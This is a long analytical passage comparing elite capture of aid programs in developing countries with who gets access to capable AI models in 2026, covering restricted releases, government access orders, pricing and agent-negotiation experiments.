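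Some losses are much easier to notice than others. When researchers asked 18 Indonesian villagers to guess the weights of packets of rice weighing 4, 6, 7 and 8 kilograms, their average guesses were 3.9, 5.5, 7.9 and 8.7. Villagers this accurate will notice when a ration is five kilograms short. They are less likely to notice missing gravel under a finished road, which may be one reason that inviting villagers to meetings in Java reduced the theft of wages but not of materials. Similarly, someone with a weak AI agent may not notice that it is costing them money.

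Citizen oversight can work because a higher authority, rather than the citizens themselves, punishes the official. In Uganda, a head teacher's complaint mattered because the central government wanted the money to arrive, partly to satisfy donors. In Indonesia, the village head had to worry that people would complain to higher authorities. Mansuri and Rao conclude that local participation increases the need for strong institutions at the center. Citizen oversight is therefore limited against capture by the center itself, since people then need a court, a free press or an election that the center doesn't control.

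The evidence is strongest for the specific entitlement, because the Indonesian government varied the information on the cards while keeping the program the same. The evidence for the other two conditions comes mostly from comparing programs and countries that differed in many other ways.

### Giving people another supplier

People who can't punish a bad official may benefit if someone else can take over the job. In another experiment with Raskin, the Indonesian government let residents of 191 villages bid for the right to distribute the rice. About 17 percent of the villages changed distributor. J-PAL reports that the markup on the official price fell by 8 percent compared with villages that received only information, and fell further where the government pushed for at least three bids. The gains were much smaller than those from the cards, perhaps because each village still had only one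 distributor at a time.

Who runs a program can matter more when the job requires judgment. Mookherjee describes an experiment in West Bengal that used local agents to select farmers for small loans. Some agents were traders who already lent money in the village, and the local government appointed the others. All earned commissions that depended on repayment. Farmers took up the loans and repaid them at similarly high rates under both kinds of agent, but only the farmers selected by traders had significantly higher farm incomes.

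Since the commissions and repayment rates were similar, the difference probably lies in which borrowers the agents chose or how they dealt with them afterwards. A trader who buys a farmer's crop has a good idea of whether another sack of fertilizer would pay off. A government appointee may know this too, but may also want to please the politicians who appointed them. Judging a credit program by its repayment rate can therefore be misleading, since by that measure the two kinds of agent would have looked equally good.

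A new supplier can also weaken the old one. Mookherjee reports that Deserranno and colleagues studied health clinics that nongovernmental organizations opened in Uganda. Where the government already had a health worker, the new clinic often hired that worker away with a higher salary. Health care got worse overall in those areas, and more infants died. In areas that had no government health worker, the clinics improved care.

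## Is access to capable AI something elites can capture?

Every program described so far had intended recipients. A government or donor decided that poor households should get rice or that schools should get money for textbooks, so researchers could measure how much went to others. Most access to AI has no intended recipients in this sense, because companies sell it to whoever will pay. Before applying the development research to AI, we should ask when anyone could take more access than the rules or purpose allow.

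### Capture and unequal purchase

An official who steers a public allocation of AI to political allies is clearly engaging in capture. So is an official who gets an ally into a restricted release, in which a company lets only selected organizations use a new model. When a rich person pays for a better model than the neighbors can afford, that is unequal purchase rather than capture, because the company offered the model to anyone at that price and the neighbors had no claim to it.

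An August 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press describes Maria, a hypothetical restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer to deny her claim, and her largest competitor to undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that times out. She may lose her restaurant, but nobody has taken any AI that was meant for her. The essay proposes a publicly funded minimum of AI use for every American. If Congress adopted this, Maria would have an entitlement that someone could capture. A provider might give her a worse model than the one the government had paid for.

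Differences in what people can pay for AI could easily do more harm than elite capture, but they need different remedies. Audits and published lists would not help Maria, who needs a cheaper or better assistant. A subsidy would help her, but it wouldn't stop an official from steering a restricted release to a friend.

A private company's restricted release can also have a purpose that someone could subvert. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered a general release too dangerous. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026), the few companies with access included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The restricted release was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Giving giant companies access isn't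 evidence of capture, since everyone who uses a company's software benefits when it fixes a flaw, but it is a reason to ask how Anthropic chose them. It would be capture if two companies maintained equally important software and only the one with better connections got access.

Discrimination by sellers is harder to classify. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point out that the leading model companies also build applications, so they compete with startups that pay to use their models. A model company could give these startups slower service or charge them more. That would be an abuse of market power, but it would be capture only if a contract or law had promised the startups equal treatment. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law that bars such unjust discrimination.

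Some proposals would restrict access permanently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for three tiers of access based on factors such as a system's capability and autonomy, with "Full-Scale Frontier AI" at the top. Under such a policy, keeping most people out of the top tier wouldn't be an exclusion error. But the policy would also define who belongs in each tier, which would make capture easier to identify.

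### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways access to AI agents can differ: availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. The agent has to be sold and legal where they live, and the necessary infrastructure has to exist. They also have to be able to afford the agent, understand its language and know how to use it.

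An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability and disposition (such as how hard it bargains), as well as the outside tools it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality. Intelligence determines which tasks the agent can do, and tools let it act rather than only advise.

Quantity is how many agents a person can run. Several agents can work on different parts of a task at once or try different approaches to the same problem. A group of weaker agents can sometimes outperform a single stronger one, especially if they differ from one another, but adding near-identical agents brings smaller and smaller gains.

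Sharp and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that agents will divide people in ways that earlier technologies didn't. First, a person with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than a worker with a better tool, who still has to do the work. Second, agents can compete directly, for example by bargaining or bidding against each other, so one person's better agent can leave someone else worse off.

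Rich people have always been able to hire lawyers and assistants, so the comparison with an employer is less new than it sounds. The speed and low cost of adding a thousandth assistant may be new. Sharp and colleagues mostly project from present trends, and they acknowledge that many of the uses they worry about are still largely unmeasured.

For elites to capture access to AI, it has to be scarce, somebody has to be able to keep people out, and that person or body needs some discretion over whom to let in. The answers differ between availability, quality and quantity:

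| | Is it scarce? | Can anyone keep people out? | Who has discretion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Basic agents usually aren't; the newest models are during a restricted release | Yes, if the model runs on a company's computers; hardly, once people have downloaded an open-weight model | Companies and governments, mainly in restricted releases |
| Quality | Yes for the newest capabilities, less so for older ones | Yes, by offering a weaker version or blocking access to tools | Model companies, and the platforms and banks that agents must connect to |
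| Quantity | Yes, because computing power is limited | Yes, through prices and usage limits | Model companies, cloud providers, and employers or agencies that divide up what they have bought |

Quality can depend on gatekeepers who have no role in building the model, such as the cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions that Sharp and colleagues mention. For example, an agent can't pay a bill if the bank won't let it connect, however intelligent the agent is.

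The quantity of AI access most resembles the benefits in the development studies, because computing power comes in countable units that someone must divide. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites policy analyses that describe access to advanced chips as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Companies that buy AI also have to ration it among their staff. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. An equal cap leaves a manager little room for favoritism, but a manager who could divide a department's AI budget freely would be in much the same position as a village head with five tons of rice to distribute.

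### Where the comparison breaks down

A village distributor can profit by keeping rice from eligible households, but a company usually profits by serving more customers. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed, at the US government's request, to release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it complained that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI was arguing for its own sales, but sellers often give more people access out of self-interest.

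That incentive is weaker when the seller is short of computing power. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that AI differs from ordinary software because every additional user uses scarce computing power. A company can copy a model's files at almost no cost, but it can't run them for everyone at once. When computing power runs short, the company has to raise prices, limit use or choose between customers.

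Outsiders may not be able to tell how scarce computing power is. In spring 2026 Anthropic proposed expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House objected partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without degrading the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), replied that "Compute is not a constraint". A gatekeeper that can't show how much capacity it has could use scarcity as an excuse to give few organizations access. The government was also using the model while trying to limit who else could. Its use may well have served the public, but it had a conflict of interest similar to that of a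 landowner who also runs the village.

A provider can also withdraw access to AI after releasing it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of July that Anthropic had restored access to it.

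Providers can also make smaller changes that attract less attention. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which a company can slow down, restrict or withdraw at any time. This differs from rice aid, where a village head can stop future deliveries but can't spoil the rice that households already have.

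A company can also help correct capture by cutting off an organization that got a model through favoritism, whereas nobody can recover rice that the wrong family has eaten. This resembles the donor's threat to stop paying a dishonest village leader, and it likewise depends on the company's willingness to act.

The most important difference may be who the elites are. In the development studies, they were mostly local, and a government could often limit their power by centralizing decisions. In AI, the gatekeepers are large companies and national governments, so many decisions are already centralized. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that efforts to keep AI safe are letting a few private companies choose who gets to do the most advanced work.

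Political scientists use the term state capture for when a narrow group shapes laws and institutions to serve itself. Dávid‑Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, argues that the concept helps explain large-scale corruption even in countries that once seemed to be secure democracies. State capture is a better model for AI than village politics is, because a company that helps write the rules for restricted releases may never need to break them. The most relevant development evidence is therefore about national elites, such as the studies of foreign aid that apparently ended up in secret bank accounts and of Pakistani politicians who chose who received cash. The finding that village leaders in Indonesia took little is much weaker evidence about what a company or a president would do.

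### Benefits that build on themselves

Capture by Indonesian village leaders reduced the programs' value by less than 1 percent, but that estimate includes only what a benefit is worth to the household that gets it. An extra bag of rice doesn't help a family get the next one, but an AI agent could help its owner win contracts, lobby officials and apply for the next allocation of AI.

Something similar already happens among AI companies, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Companies with more computing power build better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more computing power. For users, the worry is more speculative. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that model a particular person and can act for them. They argue that an organization using thousands of these agents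 to negotiate, litigate and lobby would gain power as well as productivity. They therefore want both a guaranteed minimum for everyone and limits on large-scale use.

The invented village from earlier shows how much could depend on the speed of this process. Suppose its 10 elite households and 90 other households begin with equal political weight, so the elite gets 10 percent of the budget, and better assistants then raise each elite household's weight by 10 percent a year relative to the others. After ten years, each elite household has 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the weight of any other household, and the elite gets 22 percent of the budget. If the assistants raise the weight by only 1 percent a year, the elite gets about 11 percent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether the advantage would last ten years.

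Food and AI differ less sharply than this suggests, because a family can invest cash or a loan, and a textbook can change what a child later earns. The small Indonesian estimate is therefore not a safe guide to every kind of benefit, and it is a particularly poor guide to one that might give its owner more influence over who receives later benefits.

### What if capable AI becomes cheap?

Many people would say there won't be much to capture, because useful technologies often start out expensive and then spread, and AI is getting cheaper very quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price businesses paid had fallen since August 1 by 38 percent for OpenAI and 22 percent for Anthropic. People also need little training to use a chatbot. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far beyond that of earlier,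 more technical AI tools. If a cheap model is good enough for nearly everything, an official who can get a friend access to the best one has little to offer.

Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) compares today's divide over AI with the early spread of electricity. Electricity eventually reached almost every American home, and once a farmhouse was connected, its electricity was as good as a mansion's. The best AI, however, keeps improving, so people who catch up with last year's model may still be behind. Leicht expects the capabilities of Mythos to become very cheap within a year or so, but he doesn't expect its successor to be cheaper than Mythos was. Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, also warns that falling prices won't close the gap on their own.

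Lower prices don't necessarily make quantities more equal either. A 38 percent price cut lets everyone buy about 60 percent more AI for the same money, so a company that spends a thousand times as much as Maria still gets a thousand times as much AI.

Whether privileged access to better AI matters depends on the task. Someone who needs to understand a letter from the tax office needs an assistant that can explain it correctly, and a better one would add little. Better AI matters much more in contests such as a lawsuit, a negotiation or a race to find a security flaw before an attacker does. A cheap agent that would have won last year may lose to a better one now, so even a few months of privileged access could be a large advantage.

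### Five predictions

Researchers can test whether the findings from development research apply to AI. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how many people use agents at each income level, how much paid agents outperform free ones, and how agents of different quality perform against each other in controlled contests. These measures would show inequality, but not whether it comes from elite capture or from differences in what people buy. To distinguish the two, researchers need to compare people or organizations with the same claim to access but different connections, much as the Indonesian study compared elite and ordinary households that were equally poor.

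1. Capture will be greatest where access is scarce, as with the newest models and large allocations of computing power, and slight for basic assistants. Well-connected organizations should have an advantage over equally qualified ones during a restricted release, and lose it when anyone can buy the model. Indonesia is a warning against too much confidence here. PKH reached the fewest households of the four programs studied there, yet village leaders took no extra share of it.

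2. Connections will matter more where gatekeepers don't publish their criteria. Zambia's school grants were much safer when a rule fixed them than when officials could allocate them freely. A June 2026 executive order lets AI developers work with the US government to choose "trusted partners" for early access to some models. A legal analysis on Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Researchers could compare the partners chosen under this arrangement with those chosen under published criteria.

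3. Where a program promises people AI, they will lose most in ways they can't see. A company that has to supply a million accounts is more likely to skimp on the model's quality than on the number of accounts, just as officials in Java found it easier to steal gravel from under a road than to keep cheating workers who came to the meetings. Researchers could check by running the same tasks through the program's accounts and through ordinary paid ones.

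4. People and companies that depend on one supplier will get worse treatment than those that can switch. Chiefs with few rivals did more harm in Sierra Leone. A good test would be to see what happens to startups when their model provider launches a competing product, and whether those that can easily change models keep better prices and speeds.

5. Early access will give organizations an advantage that lasts after everyone else gets the model. Researchers could compare organizations that got in early with similar ones that had to wait, ideally where a lottery decided between them. If the two groups look the same a year later, cheap technology has left little to capture. If the gap is still growing, even a short period of favoritism could do lasting harm.

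## Who gets the most capable AI today?

At the end of 2026, most people who don't use the best AI lack money, skills, or reliable electricity and internet access. Few need anyone's permission. Permission matters mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where companies decide which organizations get versions of their best models without the usual safeguards. It mattered much more in June 2026, when the US government briefly decided who could use some of the best models at all.

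### Who uses AI, and how much

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide, or about a billion people, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news story on Microsoft's report, gives 28.8 percent for the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 16.2 percent for the Global South. The United States ranked 21st, at 33 percent, while Singapore reached 64 percent.

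The gap in AI use between North and South widened from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter to 12.6 in the second. But in both quarters, people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South, so use grew at about the same rate in both regions.

Much of the gap comes from obstacles that have little to do with who controls AI, and that a fairer way of choosing who gets a restricted model would not remove. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack basics such as electricity and an internet connection. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages appear in relatively little digital text, have fewer users than their income and internet access would predict. The language problem may be easier to fix than a lack of electricity. Microsoft's later *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes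 part of Asia's recent growth to models that handle Asian languages better. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak skills, management and institutions to the obstacles.

Microsoft's measure counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who runs agents all day. Anthropic's *Economic Index* better reflects how much people use AI, but it covers only the company's own AI, Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a country with 1 percent of the people and 2 percent of the use scores 2. In September 2025, it gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age Singaporean was therefore using Claude 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. Some Nigerians will have been using a cheaper assistant instead, so the true gap in AI use may be smaller.

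In the index's January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that income per person accounted for most of the variation in use between countries, and saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up. By March, the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use had risen from 45 to 48 percent (Anthropic, 2026).

The January edition found that a US state's workforce predicted its use more clearly than its income did, with the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs explaining nearly two-thirds of the differences between states. Those differences have been shrinking. The same edition estimated that the average state's distance from equal use had fallen by roughly a quarter in three months. At that rate the distance would halve about every eight months, and Anthropic suggested that states could reach equal use in two to five years. Three months is a short period to extrapolate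 from, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March edition, gives a later estimate of five to nine years.

The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) reports mounting evidence that AI is helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead. This could be true even if Mississippi is catching up with Massachusetts, because rich neighborhoods in each state could be pulling away from poor ones, and people who use AI equally often may not gain equally from it.

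### What money buys

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and Axios reports that just over 50 million of them pay. The other 94 percent use the free version. Nearly half of US adults use chatbots, most often to look things up, and a free assistant may well be good enough for that.

The best models account for a much larger share of sessions in programming than in ordinary conversation. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus, its most capable line of models at the time of the data, accounted for 54 percent of sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, but only 10 percent of sessions in chat and in Cowork, a tool for office tasks.

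Higher-paid work also uses more computing power. Anthropic matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does that kind of task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. A token is a snippet of text, often a bit shorter than a word, and companies charge heavy users by the token. This is only indirect evidence about rich and poor users, because a receptionist who asks for help with a marketing plan would be counted as a marketing manager.

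Costs become serious with heavy use of agents. Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million in a working day, which is plausible for one that keeps rereading a large set of files. The table shows what this costs at list prices. The prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models took effect in July and come from *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026). The prices for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

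| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of one day | Cost of 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $3.20 | $64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $80 | $1,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $120 | $2,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | $240 | $4,800 |

Uber's cap of $1,500 per employee per month would pay for one Fable agent for about twelve days. Maria, the hypothetical restaurant owner in Laredo, could probably afford Luna but not a team of Fable agents. Some companies spend far more than Uber allows. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing costs his team far more than its employees do, according to Fortune. Large buyers may also get served sooner. According to Tech Policy Press, Fortune 500 companies are first in line for more tokens when computing power is short.

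### Will falling prices close the gap?

Wheeler warns that falling prices won't close the gap on their own, but prices have already fallen a long way. *Open vs. closed models*, an analysis by the investment firm Vontobel, reports that a model as good as GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023 and that open-weight models now offer similar ability for well under a dollar.

Even the best models have become cheaper per token. Fable 5.2 costs about a quarter as much per million input tokens as GPT-4 did at launch. Growing demand isn't clearly pushing prices back up, since Fortune found in September that new models weren't causing sustained rises in the price of AI computing. There are also cheaper open-weight models, the best of which are about four months behind the best closed ones on key benchmarks, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited in unvoid's *The AI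 Trap We're Walking Into*.

This is good evidence against a lasting gap in quality for everyday tasks, but weaker evidence about how much AI people can use. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one job, so a company's bill can rise while the price of each token falls. The country figures also partly support Wheeler, because Claude use became more concentrated in the top countries while AI prices fell rapidly. But Claude is a premium product, and people in poorer countries may have been adopting cheaper models that Anthropic's data don't cover. Wheeler seems right about contests such as lawsuits and negotiations, but price is becoming a minor obstacle for people with everyday questions.

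### What AI companies' own employees get

Employees of the companies that build the models have the most generous access. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

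They also found that even employees in nontechnical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced, so many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. A person with a hundred agents can't supervise each one as closely as a person with only one can, so the hundredth agent should be worth much less than the first. This gap will shrink if agents become reliable enough to need less checking.

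Employees also get new models before anyone else. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, before their November release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The company also reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

This head start is a privilege but not capture, because somebody has to test a model before release and Anthropic owes nobody else a model it hasn't yet offered. But if a company used its unreleased models to compete with its own customers, that would raise the same worry about market power as giving those customers slower service.

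### From Project Glasswing to the June shutdown

In early April, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws. The company added about 150 more organizations at the start of June, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The new members came from India and 13 richer countries, including France, Japan and Australia. None of the 14 countries is in Africa or Latin America.

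The White House published its executive order on advanced AI on the same day as this expansion. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense and security institute RUSI, explains that under the order, AI companies can volunteer to show their most capable models to the US government before showing them to any "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and the order gives no criteria for partners. An organization that wanted early access would therefore not know what it had to prove or which models it was missing.

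On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order that led the company to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI reports that the government and the company disagreed about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

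*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on June 19 that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, could still use Mythos Preview, an older version. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost its access. Anthropic's early choice of partners therefore affected who still had a Mythos model after the newer ones had gone offline.

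The government partly reversed its order on June 26. More than 100 companies and institutions could then use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). An unnamed source said they included many Fortune 500 companies, according to a story carried by ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access for 100+ trusted* (2026).

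That same day, OpenAI confirmed the restricted initial release of GPT-5.6. The risk-analysis firm RANE attributes the restriction to pressure from the Trump administration. The federal government vetted the organizations that got the models first.

Most of these restrictions ended quickly, but Mythos stayed restricted. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after nearly three weeks offline, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely soon afterwards.

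### What still requires permission

The difference between Anthropic's public and restricted models is now narrow. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9, are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organizations doing security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), large customers can also access Mythos through Anthropic's security product, but an organization doing general software or office work cannot get it.

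This makes permission much less valuable to someone looking for a general advantage. A law firm with friends in Washington would gain nothing in an ordinary lawsuit by getting Mythos instead of Fable, because the two are equally good at reading contracts. But if only one of two rival security companies has Mythos, that company can find flaws that the other's tools miss.

The group of approved users has also grown. In August, Anthropic announced that it was helping more security teams use Claude Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On November 30, it made Mythos 5.2 available to verified security teams in the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

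Access to a model before its release also still depends on permission. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its prerelease testing for the first time. The institute exists to test such models and is part of an allied government, but that didn't guarantee it access. The EU's AI Office has stronger formal powers because, as RUSI points out, a published law lets it request documents from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, with outside experts if it wishes.

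### The security case for restriction

Restricting access to a model like Mythos can protect people who never use it, because it gives defenders a head start on finding and fixing software flaws. Once someone finds a flaw, a developer has to write a fix and users have to install it, which can take weeks or longer. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can search for the same flaws and exploit them while computers are still exposed.

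By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Attackers are already using AI too. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

The security case also explains why so many of the chosen organizations are large. Fixing widely used software protects the most people, so even an honest official would probably choose many Fortune 500 companies.

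Some critics suspect that AI companies talk up the dangers to impress investors. RUSI notes that this motive has long coexisted with real concern about the dangers at these companies, and that OpenAI was releasing a model in stages as early as 2019 because of possible misuse. Glasswing's results make it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing this time.

But the head start is temporary, because open-weight models are only about four months behind on benchmarks and attackers will eventually have similar capabilities. RUSI thinks closed models still have an advantage at the hardest kinds of hacking. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in the first months after a new capability appears, and it depends on defenders using that time to fix vulnerabilities.

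Security is also a poor reason to hide how organizations get chosen. Although publishing partners' names might help attackers pick targets, publishing the selection criteria would help them much less, and it would let a hospital or water company know what it had to show to qualify.

### Capture, inequality or unknown

No public evidence from 2026 proves that anyone captured access to AI. The gaps in access that the market creates between Singapore and Nigeria, or between Uber and Maria, are inequality rather than capture, however much harm they do.

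ENISA's loss of access wasn't capture in the strict sense either. Constantin observes that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access. If the rule was meant to keep powerful models away from foreigners, cutting off a European agency served that purpose. But it worked against the purpose of Glasswing, since Europeans and Americans run much of the same software and a flaw that ENISA misses can hurt both. The episode mainly shows how much foreign organizations, even friendly ones, depend on decisions in Washington.

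India's access is harder to judge. Its software industry association and its technology ministry held meetings to ask for access to Mythos, and some weeks later Anthropic let in fewer than ten Indian organizations. India may have gained access ahead of countries that needed the model more because it lobbied well, or Anthropic may have found the request reasonable given India's enormous software industry. Neither Anthropic nor the recipients have named the organizations, so outsiders can't check whether they maintain important systems or merely have good connections.

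The government's choices in late June leave the same uncertainty, and the stakes for companies were higher. RUSI says early-access status can help an AI company win government contracts and keep competitors out. It also warns that capture can run the other way, with the government bending AI companies to its wishes. Each company negotiates alone, and one that has just been through a public fight with Washington has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. These are good reasons to expect favoritism but not proof of it, since Indonesia's village heads did not take a large extra share of PKH even though they also had reasons to.

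A simple count could help show whether ties to officials affect which organizations the government clears. Suppose that 300 US organizations maintain equally important software, that 60 of them have close ties to officials, and that the government clears 100 of the 300. If ties make no difference, about 20 of the 60 should be cleared. If 40 are cleared, chance is a very poor explanation. This comparison requires a list of the organizations that the government cleared and a list of similar ones that it didn't. Neither list is public, so outsiders would struggle to tell a fair selection from a corrupt one.

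## How can a better assistant turn into wealth and power?

Favoritism in access to AI matters more if the favored people gain a lot from it. Steering a stronger assistant to a friend is a minor injustice if it earns them only a few extra dollars, but the harm can grow for years if that money also buys influence over who gets the next model. Researchers have measured the financial gains in several experiments. The claim that these gains lead to lasting power is mostly a forecast, although some of the reasoning draws on evidence from oil-rich states and past coups.

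### What a stronger agent wins in a bargain

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a small classified-ads market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco and let AI agents do all the trading (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, negotiated in ordinary English and closed deals without checking with its owner. The goods were real and included a snowboard, a broken folding bicycle and 19 ping-pong balls.

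Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, people were randomly assigned an agent that used either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know about the difference. Only one of the all-Opus versions counted, and people met afterwards to swap the goods their agents had traded in it. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

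In the markets that mixed the two models, people with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its owner 12 or 13 percent on a typical item. One bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when its seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku.

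The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Someone whose bicycle sells for $38 has no way of knowing it could have sold for $65, and people rarely hold anyone accountable for a loss they can't see.

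Participants also ranked their results from all four markets side by side, which should have made the difference easier to spot. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be unlikely by chance. Some may also have cared more about getting the right items than about saving a few dollars.

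People also couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain harder. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less.

This was a small experiment in which volunteers from an AI company traded with colleagues using money they had been given. Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals, in which case the price estimates overstate its skill at haggling. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth buying.

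Independent researchers have also found that stronger agents have an advantage, though a weak agent seems to cost sellers more than buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain over cars, electronics and homes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows the results when one side had a weaker agent.

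| Experiment | When the buyer's agent is weaker | When the seller's agent is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's secondhand market | Buyer pays about 12% more | Seller gets about 13% less |
| Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 against weaker models | Buyer pays 1–2% more | Seller gets 7–14% less |
| Liang and Xu, GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | Buyer's share of the joint profit falls from 38% to 35% | Seller's share falls from 62% to 48% |

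List prices probably explain why weak buyers lost so little in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled about 6 percent below the list price, so a buyer who didn't bargain at all would have lost only that discount. A weak seller could lose much more by accepting a price close to the wholesale cost. A published price therefore protects buyers with bad agents, much as the price printed on Indonesia's rice cards helped poor households.

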